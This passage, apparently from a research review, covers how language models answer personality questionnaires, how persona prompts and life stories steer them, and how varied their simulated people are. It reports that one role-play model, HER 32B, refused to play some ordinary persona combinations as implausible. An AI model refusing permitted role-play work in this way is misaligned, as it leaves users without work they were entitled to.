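A change in which digit the models choose most often cannot explain the whole pattern. If post-training had only moved the models from answering 3 on every item to answering 4, openness and agreeableness would have risen on the BFI, but so would neuroticism. Neuroticism fell instead, which suggests that the content of the statements affected at least the chat models' answers.

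The chat models' scores also varied less over repeated runs with different system prompts and temperatures. The paper gives two sets of figures for this:

- **40.0% and 45.1%:** the fall in "variability" for the Big Five and for self-regulation. The introduction gives these figures without naming the measure.
- **60 to 66%:** the fall in median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from the middle score. Rare extreme answers hardly affect it.

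If the first pair refers to standard deviations, which are sensitive to extreme answers, both sets could be right. The paper also used Levene's test, which checks whether two groups have equal variance, and found that variance fell significantly for five of the six scores, all but agreeableness.

This greater variation in base models could come from guessing or from a change of character between runs. If a model picks each digit at random, its answers to a single item have a standard deviation of 1.41, and its average over nine items still has a standard deviation of 0.47. A model that writes as a different person in each run would also produce varied scores, so the variance of the trait scores alone isn't enough to tell the two apart. But in the second case, the answers to items on the same trait would rise and fall together.

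The base models' conscientiousness and agreeableness scores predicted self-regulation in the same direction as in people, which suggests that their answers were not all noise. In the chat models, all five traits predicted self-regulation, more strongly than in the base models and in a pattern that mostly matches studies of people. But each regression pools six models, so the base-model result may come partly from differences between models rather than from consistent answers within any one model.

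### Instability and flattering answers in chat models

Post-training makes the answers more stable, but they still vary. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave the BFI and the SD3 to 25 open chat models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. They used their test framework, PERSIST, to present the questions in 250 random orders, mostly at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most likely token. Larger models answered more consistently, but even above 400 billion parameters the standard deviation for a single question was more than 0.3.

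The paper treats this as a serious safety problem, but as a measurement error in a questionnaire it is fairly modest. A model that answers "4" in nine runs out of ten and "5" in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. An average over nine items would vary less, unless the order shifted all nine answers in the same direction.

Several measures that might have helped did not:

- **Earlier answers in the context:** Keeping them made models below 50 billion parameters less consistent. It made the four larger models more consistent.
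- **Reasoning:** Models that wrote out their reasoning first generally gave more variable answers.
- **Adapted statements:** The authors replaced "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", and made similar changes elsewhere. Variability stayed about the same.

The first result complicates the advice to keep earlier answers in the context so that one speaker answers the whole questionnaire. With a small model, keeping them could make the scores depend on the order of the questions. PERSIST included no base models, so it is unknown whether the same happens with them. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) varies each part of the prompt to measure how much the wording alone affects BFI and SD3 scores, but it also uses only chat models.

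Answers vary more under some personas than others. A persona prompt for a Buddhist monk made answers less variable than the Assistant's, while a prompt based on the clinical criteria for schizophrenia made them more variable. An experiment that compares the most extreme scores under different personas therefore needs more runs for some personas than for others.

Chat models also tend to give socially desirable answers. In the 2024 study by Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, larger models playing the Assistant scored higher on the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire's Lie scale, which measures this tendency in people. PERSIST found that larger models scored higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism and all three dark traits. Some of these averages were outside the usual human range.

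Song and colleagues argue that it is easy to flatter oneself on a questionnaire because the items reveal what they measure, and they cite Salecha and colleagues (2024) on this bias. For example, "Has a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness. When the researchers asked chat models which trait a BFI item measured, the models' average F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.83. The score was 0.09 for replies to everyday questions that human raters had linked to a trait or value.

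They then rewrote the items to be less obvious, for example changing "Is talkative" to "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". They measured consistency with η², the share of the variation in item scores that the target trait accounts for. On the BFI, η² fell from 0.49 to 0.24, where grouping items at random would give 0.09. About half of the apparent consistency depended on the wording, although the rewritten items may also be harder to judge or measure the traits less well.

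Song and colleagues repeated this comparison on four pairs of base and chat models. On a questionnaire about personal values, post-training raised η² from 0.42 to 0.61 with the original items but left it at about 0.45 with the rewritten ones. Post-training seems to have strengthened the models' response to obvious cues, though four pairs are weak evidence (p = 0.0625) and the BFI showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Random grouping would give an η² of only 0.23, so the base models' 0.42 shows that their answers depended to some extent on the content of the statements, unlike those of the older base models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested.

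### Formats that suit base models better

One alternative is to drop the rating scale and score ordinary text. Song and colleagues used 104 real questions from chatbot users and people seeking advice, each with five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how well the replies matched their own thinking, which made it possible to link some replies to traits. A model's score for a trait is the average log probability it gives to the replies linked with that trait. This suits a base model in principle, because pretraining teaches it to assign probabilities to text.

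The reply scores did not match the questionnaire scores. In eight chat models, the long and short versions of the BFI ranked the five traits similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The average correlation between the long BFI and the reply scores was only 0.26, ranging from −0.50 to 0.90 across models, as one might expect with just five traits to rank. Scores for replies linked to the same trait were also no more similar than scores for replies grouped at random.

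This could mean that the traits in the questionnaires have little to do with how the models write. But the log probability of a reply also depends on its length, vocabulary and topic, which could hide a real difference in personality. People's own ratings of the replies did show a faint structure for values (η² of 0.08, against 0.02 by chance). The method may be too weak to measure one model's traits precisely, but it could still work for comparing a callous persona with a kind one in the same model, since the replies' length and topic would be the same for both.

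*MindShift* (2025) keeps the questionnaire but asks its questions indirectly, so that a model answers by completing a piece of text. The test is meant to work on both base and chat models, and the study covers 41 models. Its accuracy measure is how often a persona with a stronger version of a trait scores higher than one with a weaker version. Like Spearman's ρ, this measure does not show the inducible range.

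The most encouraging results for base models come from Hsu and colleagues, who gave each model a real person's answers to continue from. The prompt opens with an instruction, then lists one student's answers to every item of one questionnaire and asks for that student's rating of an item from another. The 272 students had completed seven questionnaires, on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and the Big Five, and the researchers used each questionnaire in turn as the source of the listed answers. These answers give the model up to 28 examples of the format and describe the student in far more detail than a single fact such as a favourite holiday would.

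Hsu and colleagues tested whether seven pairs of base and chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, reproduced the correlations between scales found in the students, such as the one between loneliness and satisfaction with life. All the models received the same plain text. Larger models generally reproduced the correlations more closely. The base versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 14B came close to the agreement between two random halves of the student sample, which would have been impossible if they had ignored the statements.

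Post-training made the correlations stronger. The researchers measured this with a slope that equals 1 when the correlations differ from one another as much in the model as in the students. The slope rose from 1.00 in the base version of Llama 8B to 1.35 in the chat version, and from 1.28 to 1.53 for Qwen 14B. In both pairs the base model was closer to the students, while the chat model exaggerated how strongly the traits are related. Part of the excess could come from errors in the students' answers, which weaken the human correlations. After a correction for this using whole questionnaires, the slopes were still 1.19 to 1.39 in models with at least 7 billion parameters. A correction using all 16 subscales brought them below 1, but some of those subscales are very short and unreliable.

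These findings weaken the case that base models cannot take questionnaires at all. The models in the two studies differ in age and training as well as in the prompts they received, so the format may not be the only reason for the better results. The test used ordinary students and measured correlations, so it did not show how disagreeable a character the base model could portray. An experimenter could test this by filling in the first questionnaire as an extremely disagreeable person would. Hsu and colleagues tried 243 invented Big Five profiles, but only on the chat version of Qwen 14B and to study its internal states.

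## Prompting chat models toward chosen Big Five profiles

Most experiments that aim for a chosen Big Five profile use chat models, because these usually answer questionnaires consistently enough to score. Without a base model for comparison, the experiments can show how much range remains after post-training but not how much was lost. A base model would have to show a wider range than the chat models to indicate a loss. On a single trait, the strongest chat models already cover almost the whole scale.

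### P² and the nine-level method

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues made one of the first systematic attempts to prompt language models toward chosen Big Five traits. They assembled a questionnaire for language models, the Machine Personality Inventory, mostly from IPIP items. They also devised Personality Prompting, or P², a method that combines findings from psychology with the model's own knowledge to write a persona prompt for a chosen trait. They tested the prompted model with the questionnaire and with vignettes, which describe a situation for the model to respond to. In their view, P² brings out a personality that the model "possessed but not expressed", which is close to the simulator account.

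With no persona, three base models scored 2.17 to 2.92 on agreeableness and three post-trained models scored 3.50 to 4.39, compared with a human average of 3.66. The difference between the two groups is hard to interpret because the models were not matched pairs and the two lowest-scoring base models answered very inconsistently.

Serapio-García and colleagues set out to control how strong a trait is as well as its direction. Their method has four steps:

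1. **Collect adjectives.** They started from 70 adjectives that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had linked to the Big Five, arranged in opposites such as "silent" and "talkative". They matched these to the five traits and to the 30 narrower facets that the IPIP-NEO measures, such as trust and modesty within agreeableness. A specialist in psychological testing wrote more adjectives to fill the gaps, for a total of 104.
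2. **Set the level.** Qualifiers turn each pair into nine levels, from extremely silent (level 1) and very silent (level 2) through a bit silent (level 4) to extremely talkative (level 9).
3. **Write the description.** All the adjectives for the trait get the same qualifier and go into a first-person sentence, next to one of the 50 bland self-descriptions from the reliability tests.
4. **Give the questionnaire.** The model rates each of the 300 IPIP-NEO statements separately, with the description repeated every time.

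A prompt for level 2 of extraversion looks roughly like this:

> For the following task, respond in a way that matches this description: "I like to remodel homes. I'm very introverted, very unenergetic, very silent, very timid, very inactive, very unassertive and very unadventurous." Evaluating the statement, "I am the life of the party", please rate how accurately this describes you on a scale from 1 to 5.

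The full version also explains what the five ratings mean. Five traits at nine levels make 45 target profiles. With 50 self-descriptions per profile, that comes to 2,250 prompts and 675,000 answers for each model.

The example also shows a weakness of the method. A model needs to know little more than the meanings of the words to infer that a "very timid" and "very silent" person is not the life of the party. A good score therefore shows that the model can work out what the adjectives imply for each statement, but not that it can portray a person.

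### Results for one trait and for five

The table gives median agreeableness scores under the lowest and highest prompts, and each model's inducible range averaged over the five traits. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which every prompt set all five traits to an extreme.

| Chat model | Agreeableness, lowest to highest | Average range, one trait set | Average range, all five set |
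|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.80 to 3.89 | 1.55 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 to 4.12 | 2.73 | 1.25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.37 to 4.41 | 3.14 | 1.33 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 2.37 to 4.12 | 2.01 | 0.62 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 1.50 to 4.55 | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 1.23 to 4.69 | 3.67 | 2.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.62 to 4.29 | 2.46 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.31 to 4.41 | 2.95 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o | 1.07 to 4.66 | 3.54 | 2.52 |

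Flan-PaLM 540B had the largest average range, 3.67 out of a possible 4.00, and Mistral 7B had the smallest, 0.78. Larger models had larger ranges within each family, but size was not the only factor. A 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM that Google had trained with a different balance of model size and data had a range of 3.38 on agreeableness, almost the same as the 3.46 of Flan-PaLM 540B.

In eight of the twelve chat models, the lowest median agreeableness score was closer to 1 than the highest median was to 5. GPT-4o got within 0.07 points of the bottom of the scale but only within 0.34 of the top. Mixtral was the clearest exception, with scores from 2.23 to 4.47. On a questionnaire, then, most of these models were no harder to make disagreeable than agreeable. If post-training creates an agent whose values limit its roles, low agreeableness should be harder to reach, since the adjectives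 for it include "immoral", "dishonest" and "selfish". However, rating a statement harms nobody, so such an agent's values might not affect its answers.

Setting all five traits at once was much harder than setting one. Serapio-García and colleagues tested all 32 combinations of extremely high and extremely low traits, again with 50 self-descriptions each. GPT-4o's lowest median for agreeableness rose from 1.07 with single-trait prompts to 1.88 with five-trait prompts. In Llama 2 13B, five-trait prompts that included extremely low neuroticism produced a median of 3.79 for that trait, on the anxious side of the scale, compared with 1.70 when neuroticism was the only trait in the prompt.

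The researchers attribute the advantage of larger models to a greater capacity to keep track of several descriptions at once. Part of the lost range may also come from contradictory prompts, because the traits overlap in ordinary language. The adjective list describes someone extremely low in both extraversion and neuroticism as extremely timid and also extremely at ease. Such a person is hard to imagine, and a model might reasonably produce something in between. A life story could reconcile the two traits, for example by describing a contented man who dreads parties and arranges his life to avoid them.

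### Matching a whole profile

A median can also hide how rarely a model gets all five traits right at once. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*. They first tried to improve five models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-3.5, by training them further on about 2,100 personal essays whose writers were labelled high or low on each trait. One form of training taught the models to write the essays. Another, used on every model except GPT-3.5, taught them to prefer an essay by a writer with the target profile to one by a writer with a different profile.

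For each of the 32 high-low profiles, the model wrote an essay and then answered IPIP-NEO items with the essay in its context. It passed only if all five scores fell on the correct side. Guessing would match one profile in 32 on average, and no model matched more than three. Gemma 7B managed three without the extra training, two after learning to write the essays and one after the preference training. With so few profiles, even three is weak evidence of skill, since pure guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. (The paper's "base" column includes GPT-3.5, so it means models without this extra training, not base models.)

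A model can do fairly well on single traits and still fail this test. If it gets each trait right 62% of the time, independently of the others, it will match all five about 9% of the time, or in about three profiles out of 32. At 80% accuracy per trait, it would still match all five only about a third of the time. Rajput and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated their success by scoring traits one at a time.

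The extra training reduced the variability of the answers by roughly 15 to 33%, but a model can consistently give the wrong profile. The essays may be poor training data, because people writing freely reveal their traits only indirectly. In one essay, a student living at home described a fun night out and a wish for more. The trained GPT-3.5 classed the student as extraverted, but the essay was labeled introverted. Versions of three models with their safety restrictions removed did about as badly, so refusals were probably not the main obstacle.

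These results may not carry over to stronger models or better prompts. Four of the five models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the prompts specified each trait only as "positive" or "negative", which is a confusing way to request neuroticism. GPT-3.5's results fit the nine-level experiment. With all five traits set in that experiment, its agreeableness medians were 2.86 and 3.58, so close to the midpoint that many individual profiles must have landed on the wrong side. GPT-4o's medians were 1.88 and 4.32, so its profiles could vary much more without crossing the midpoint.

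### Models that seem to resist persona prompts

Some studies have found chat models hard to change with persona prompts. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024) tested 12 open chat models with 3.8 to 46.7 billion parameters and concluded that most were "closed-minded", meaning that they kept their own profile whatever persona they were given. The models took the 44-item BFI and a version of the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or choices, such as introverted or extraverted. Each persona prompt described one type or one Big Five trait at length, and the researchers repeated each test 30 times.

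The conclusion rests mainly on the Myers-Briggs results. SOLAR, a model with about 10 billion parameters, matched the requested type 79% of the time at a temperature near zero. Dolphin reached 65%, NeuralChat 58% and Llama 3 8B 52%, and the other eight were below 30%. Four of those eight, Mistral, Mixtral, Vicuna and Llama 2 7B, were right about 6% of the time, or once in 16, as a model would be if it gave the same type for every persona. Mistral, for example, always scored as ESFJ, a warm and supportive type.

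Like whole-profile matching, this test gives no partial credit. A model that gets each of the four choices right 73% of the time will produce the correct type only 28% of the time, and 28% was Llama 2 13B's score. Models that seem closed-minded on this measure may still have shifted considerably toward the persona.

On the BFI, nine of the 12 models did respond to the prompts. However, La Cava and Tagarelli only tried to raise traits, and they reported the change as a percentage of the unprompted score, which makes a trait that starts high look immovable:

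| Model and trait | Reported change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, conscientiousness | 0% | It started at 5.0, the maximum |
| Llama 2 13B, extraversion | +3.8% | It rose from about 4.8 to 5.0 |
| NeuralChat, agreeableness | +25% | It rose from 4.0 to 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, neuroticism | +233% | It rose from 1.5 to 5.0 |

All four reached the top of the scale. The effect on neuroticism is large mostly because chat models start with low scores on it. None of the prompts were designed to lower a trait, so the BFI results also don't show whether these models would have resisted a disagreeable persona.

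Mistral's and Mixtral's scores did not change on any of the five traits at the low temperature, which a ceiling cannot explain. But Serapio-García and colleagues shifted the scores of the same version of Mixtral by 2.2 to 3.2 points, depending on the trait, so the difference must lie in the prompts or the procedure. The persona was in the system message and may never have reached these two models because of how their chat format handled that message, which would leave their scores unchanged.

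Model size does not explain the differences either. Mixtral was the largest of the 12 models and among the least responsive. NeuralChat and Dolphin have the same Mistral architecture and number of parameters (7 billion) as the unresponsive Mistral chat model, but they followed persona prompts fairly well. If the system message did reach all three, how developers do post-training matters a great deal, and researchers could learn little about post-training in general by comparing one base model with one chat model.

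### A steerability index and its ceiling

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, accounted more explicitly for the starting point. They put one or more statements, such as "I often ignore other people's needs and happiness", in the system prompt as principles for the model to follow. They then asked the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait, and checked whether "yes" or "no" was the more probable reply. The test covered 32 dimensions, including four of the Big Five traits, narcissism, psychopathy and political views.

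The answers give a probability distribution for how strongly the model shows each trait. The index for steering upward with k statements is

γ<sub>k</sub><sup>+</sup> = [W(p, p<sup>max</sup>) − W(p<sub>k</sub>, p<sup>max</sup>)] / W(p<sup>max</sup>, p<sup>min</sup>)

Here p is the distribution with no persona, and p<sub>k</sub> is the distribution after steering. p<sup>max</sup> is the distribution of a model that always answers in favour of the trait, and p<sup>min</sup> is that of a model that always answers against it. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Because p<sup>max</sup> lies entirely at the top of the scale, the index equals the rise in the average score divided by the full range. The downward index works the same way, with p<sup>min</sup> in place of p<sup>max</sup>.

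Because the index divides by the full range, a model that starts near one end of the scale can't score well for moving further toward that end. Llama 3 8B scored 0.978 out of 1 for agreeableness with no persona, so its upward index could not exceed about 0.02, while its downward index could be close to 1. Miehling and colleagues found that the models they tested were generally easier to steer down than up, and they acknowledge that skewed starting points contribute to this.

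Their published baselines allow an estimate of how much. The table compares the average room each model had across the 32 dimensions with the average effect of a single statement. The effects cover only four groups of dimensions, so the comparison is rough.

| Model | Room to rise | Effect upward | Room to fall | Effect downward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Granite 7B | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.16 |

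When prompted with one statement, Llama 3 8B moved most of the available distance in both directions, so it shifted further one way than the other almost entirely because it started out agreeable and conscientious. Granite 7B moved less than a quarter of the available distance in either direction. It had plenty of room to move and is nearly the same size as Llama 3 8B, so neither lack of room nor model size explains its small shift. It may be worse at drawing conclusions from a single statement, as the researchers suggest when they link steerability to learning from context.

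Longer answers showed the same shift. When asked whether it often starts arguments, Llama 3 8B with no persona described itself as a neutral AI assistant. With the statement about ignoring other people's needs in its prompt, it said that it loves to "stir the pot". Adding more statements usually strengthened the effect, but sometimes moved Phi-3 medium back toward its starting point.

Ceiling effects would also distort a comparison between base and chat models. If post-training had only made the default character more agreeable, the chat model would seem harder to make agreeable and easier to make disagreeable, even though both models could reach the same scores.

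### Persona collapse

A model can reach both ends of a personality scale and still produce little variety, for example if it can play only the two extremes. *The Chameleon's Limit* measures this lack of variety, which it calls persona collapse, in eight chat models, four general-purpose and four built for role-play.

Each persona was a list of 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, hobbies and a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. The researchers drew 2,000 random combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or impossible, such as a five-year-old accountant. They kept unusual but realistic ones, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant. They used the remaining 1,144 personas in prompts that asked for answers to the 44-item BFI, judgments on 131 moral dilemmas and three self-introductions per persona. They compared the BFI answers with those of 2,058 people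 in the United States.

A respondent's 44 answers define a point in a 44-dimensional space, where respondents who answer alike are close together. Three measures describe how the simulated points fill the space.

**Coverage** is the share of real people who have a simulated persona nearby:

Coverage = (1/N<sub>h</sub>) Σ<sub>j</sub> 1[dist(h<sub>j</sub>, G) ≤ r<sub>k</sub>(h<sub>j</sub>)]

N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people, h<sub>j</sub> is one person's point and G is the set of simulated points. dist gives the distance from h<sub>j</sub> to the nearest point in G, and r<sub>k</sub>(h<sub>j</sub>) is the distance from h<sub>j</sub> to the k-th nearest other person. The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A coverage of 0.40 means that 60% of the people have no simulated point within their own distance r<sub>k</sub>(h<sub>j</sub>).

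**Uniformity** measures whether the personas form clumps. It compares m randomly chosen locations z<sub>t</sub> with m randomly chosen personas g<sub>t</sub>:

H = Σ<sub>t</sub> dist(z<sub>t</sub>, G) / [Σ<sub>t</sub> dist(z<sub>t</sub>, G) + Σ<sub>t</sub> dist(g<sub>t</sub>, G)]

For a persona, dist is the distance to the nearest other persona. If the personas are scattered at random, the two sums are about equal and H is near 0.5. If the personas form tight groups, each has a close neighbour while most random locations are far from any persona, and H approaches 1. If the personas lie on an evenly spaced grid, H falls toward 0.

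**Complexity** estimates how many independent ways the personas differ from their neighbours:

LID(x) = −[ (1/(k − 1)) Σ<sub>ℓ=1</sub><sup>k−1</sup> log( r<sub>ℓ</sub>(x) / r<sub>k</sub>(x) ) ]<sup>−1</sup>

LID stands for local intrinsic dimensionality, and r<sub>ℓ</sub>(x) is the distance from persona x to its ℓ-th nearest neighbour. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a flat surface the number quadruples, and in a solid it grows eightfold. The formula estimates the dimension from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the radius. Complexity is needed alongside coverage because a single curve winding through the space could pass close to most people while its points varied along only one dimension.

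The table shows the BFI results. Fidelity is Spearman's ρ between the assigned trait level and the score. Separation is Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of the high and low personas divided by the standard deviation within those groups.

| | Coverage | Uniformity (H) | Complexity | Fidelity (ρ) | Separation (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
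| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen 32B (role-play) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER 32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

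No model resembles the human sample on all three measures. Qwen3 4B has the best coverage but only half the human complexity. CoSER-Llama 8B answered "3" 84% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her looks the most varied by complexity and uniformity, but its personas are mostly unlike any real respondent and hardly follow their assigned traits. Random answering would produce the same pattern. Three self-introductions by the same persona also differed almost as much as three by different personas, which supports this explanation.

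### How exaggerated the personas are

The five models with a fidelity above 0.9 all have separations above 6. *The Chameleon's Limit* compares these separations with differences between groups of people, where 2 counts as huge. That comparison is too harsh, because those human groups are not selected for the trait. If researchers measured a normally distributed trait without error and sorted people into equal thirds, the top and bottom thirds would be about 4 standard deviations apart, and ρ would be about 0.94. If "high" and "low" meant the top and bottom tenths, the gap would be about 8.5.

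Three of the five models exceed even that. This reflects a lack of variety within each group at least as much as a large distance between the groups. Two averages on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4 points, so a d of 13.7 means that the standard deviation within the groups is no more than 0.3 points. Qwen3 32B's "high" personas all had nearly the same score, whatever their age, job or country.

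The nine-level method can produce scores between the extremes, so the main thing missing is the variety of people behind each score. For example, a trusting but rude person and a polite but suspicious one can both score 3.5 on agreeableness. The five high-fidelity models had a complexity of 4.6 to 6.8, which suggests that such differences largely disappear. Random error may explain part of the gap in complexity between these models and people, since careless human answers raise complexity, as MiniMax-M2-Her's apparently random answers do.

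The prompts probably contribute as well. Three levels for each of five traits allow only 243 combinations, so a model that used only these traits would produce 243 clumps. Variety within a combination has to come from the other 21 attributes, which the models used unevenly. Self-introductions mentioned the persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but social class only 23%. In the moral dilemmas, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the differences in answers. Increasing the number of personas of the same kind from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage and complexity only a little.

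Collapse also depended on the task. CoSER-Llama 8B, the most uniform model on the BFI, produced the most complex answers to the moral dilemmas, while Qwen3 4B had the best coverage on the BFI and produced the least complex moral answers. One questionnaire is therefore not enough to judge how varied a model's characters are.

### Training for role-play

Training a model to play characters well can evidently make its characters more alike. Further training on characters from literature reduced coverage from 0.47 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.16 in CoSER-Llama 8B. Similar training reduced it from 0.64 in Qwen3 32B to 0.56 in CoSER-Qwen 32B. HER 32B also started from Qwen3 32B but had reinforcement learning as well, and its coverage was only 0.38, although its complexity was somewhat higher.

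HER 32B also refused some personas outright. It rejected an accountant partly because high neuroticism and low agreeableness might not suit a stable accounting career. Under the simulator account, a model trained only on text should be able to combine traits in unusual ways, but HER 32B, a chat model, declined a combination that is not very rare. It named the traits and worked out how they would fit together, so the refusal does not show that it lacked the ability to combine them.

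These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of post-training, because Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B were already chat models before the role-play training. The study excludes base models on the grounds that they do not reliably follow persona instructions, which would make a poor result ambiguous. It also excludes the largest proprietary systems. Within the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model separated its personas far more sharply than the 4-billion-parameter model, so greater size alone did not make the simulated people more lifelike.

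## Base models given life stories or samples of speech

Base models do not reliably follow persona instructions, but they can continue a life story or a conversation in the same speaker's voice without them. Studies that supply the persona this way are the main evidence that base models adopt characters freely. These studies compare a model's survey answers, conversation or choices with those of real people. When they test both base and chat models, the base model usually matches people more closely. Most of these studies do not measure personality traits, so they are only indirect evidence of the range of personality profiles a model can be made to show.

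### From life stories to survey answers

Moon and colleagues call their method Anthology. It turns a base model into a set of simulated survey respondents in four steps:

1. The base model receives the question "Tell me about yourself" and writes a life story as the answer. Repeating this produced about 10,000 stories. One narrator recalls a childhood of near-starvation and a mother who could not resist buying roses.
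2. The model answers demographic questions as the narrator, several times each, because a story rarely states the person's age, income and education outright. The answers give a probability for each category.
3. The researchers pair every real respondent in a survey with a story whose narrator probably has the same demographic traits, and add those traits to the story.
4. The model answers the survey questions in order, with the story and its earlier answers still in the context.

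The pairing in step 3 uses a score for each respondent i and narrator j:

w(h<sub>i</sub>, v<sub>j</sub>) = ∏<sub>l</sub> P(d<sub>jl</sub> = t<sub>il</sub>)

Here t<sub>il</sub> is the respondent's value on demographic trait l, and P(d<sub>jl</sub> = t<sub>il</sub>) is the probability that the narrator has the same value. If a narrator is a woman with probability 0.8, over 65 with probability 0.5 and without a degree with probability 0.9, the score for a 70-year-old woman without a degree is 0.36. "Greedy" matching gives each respondent the highest-scoring story, even if another respondent already has it. An alternative method uses each story only once. The score does not include personality, so the narrators have whatever traits their stories imply.

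Moon and colleagues tested the method on three Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, about food and medicine, politics, and AI. They compared life stories with two shorter prompts that list demographic facts, one as a biography and the other as questions and answers. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers to the food and medicine survey, where lower is better. The distance between two random halves of the human sample is 0.057.

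| Prompt | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, chat | Mixtral 8x22B, base | Mixtral 8x22B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short biography | 0.254 | 0.462 | 0.260 | 0.532 |
| Questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.422 | 0.347 | 0.567 |
| Life story, greedy matching | 0.227 | 0.413 | 0.247 | 0.472 |

Post-training affects the results here far more than the form of the prompt does. Replacing the biography with a life story brings the base Llama model's answers about 0.03 closer to people's, while switching from the chat model to the base model brings them about 0.2 closer with any of the three prompts. Model size also matters, since the base version of Llama 3 8B scored 0.416 with life stories, no better than the 70-billion-parameter chat model.

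The paper's headline gains are 18% in matching the distribution of answers and 27% in consistency, which is how well the simulated answers reproduce the correlations between questions. Both figures are the improvement from greedy matching over assigning the stories at random, divided by the better score. Divided by the worse score, the gains are 16% and 21%. Compared with the better of the two short prompts, life stories reduced the distance from human answers on this survey by only about 5% in each base model. On the other two surveys, Mixtral came closer to human answers with the short biography than with matched life stories.

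Random matching did worse than either short prompt in the Llama model (0.270), probably because the researchers add the respondent's demographic traits to the story, and a mismatched story contradicts them. A life story therefore seems to help only if the story and the traits could plausibly describe the same person.

Moon and colleagues suggest that post-training makes a model converge on a single persona. The distances between chat models' answers and human answers fit that explanation, but they also fit a shift in opinion among personas that still vary. If half the public approves of a new food technology, a chat model's answers will be far from the public's whether all of its personas approve or only most of them do. Moon and colleagues also say that chat models' opinions are skewed, for example toward political liberalism.

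In *Anamnesis*, Yu, Suh and colleagues (2026), another Berkeley group that shares members with the first, repeated the surveys with Llama 3.1 8B. Life stories again did better than lists of demographic facts, this time by a wide margin (0.147 against 0.235 on the food and medicine survey). But the list had scored 0.432 with Llama 3 8B in the original study, so the newer model and different procedure evidently changed the results more than the life stories did.

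### Longer interviews

A short life story leaves much of a person undefined. To define the speaker more fully, *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) had base models answer a series of open questions from an oral-history project, with all earlier answers kept in the context. The interviews averaged about 2,500 tokens, and many reached 5,000, ten times the average length of an Anthology story.

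Over such long texts, base models can contradict themselves or drift off topic. A narrator born and raised in California may later claim to have always lived in another state. Some answers ended in computer code, and others in a credit for hurdy-gurdy sounds. To keep the personas coherent, Kang and colleagues had a chat model check every answer, though the base model still wrote all of them. The chat model rejected only factual contradictions and text that did not belong in an interview, and the base model then wrote a new answer. With Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, this filter reduced the distance from human answers by 41% for simulated Democrats and 54% for simulated Republicans.

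Such a filter could also remove believable characters. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) warn that real people are often inconsistent, for instance because they have dementia or are lying. A filter that rejects every contradiction would make a habitual liar hard to simulate.

When Kang and colleagues increased the number of interview questions from one to ten, the average interview grew from 598 to 2,107 words and the simulated answers moved steadily closer to human ones, as the mixture formula predicts. They did not vary interview length for chat models, so the test cannot show whether a long enough story would close the gap between base and chat models.

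The surveys in this study asked American partisans about their own party and the other one. The hostility gap is the difference between how a party's supporters and its opponents rate its members on qualities such as morality and intelligence. Dividing this gap by Cohen's d gives the spread of individual answers. The table shows the figures for Democrats, and those for Republicans are similar.

| Respondents | Hostility gap | Cohen's d | Implied spread |
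|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B base, demographic questions and answers | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| Mixtral 8x22B base, Anthology story | 0.71 | 0.66 | 1.07 |
| Mixtral 8x22B base, long interview | 1.26 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o (chat model) | 1.26 | 3.63 | 0.35 |

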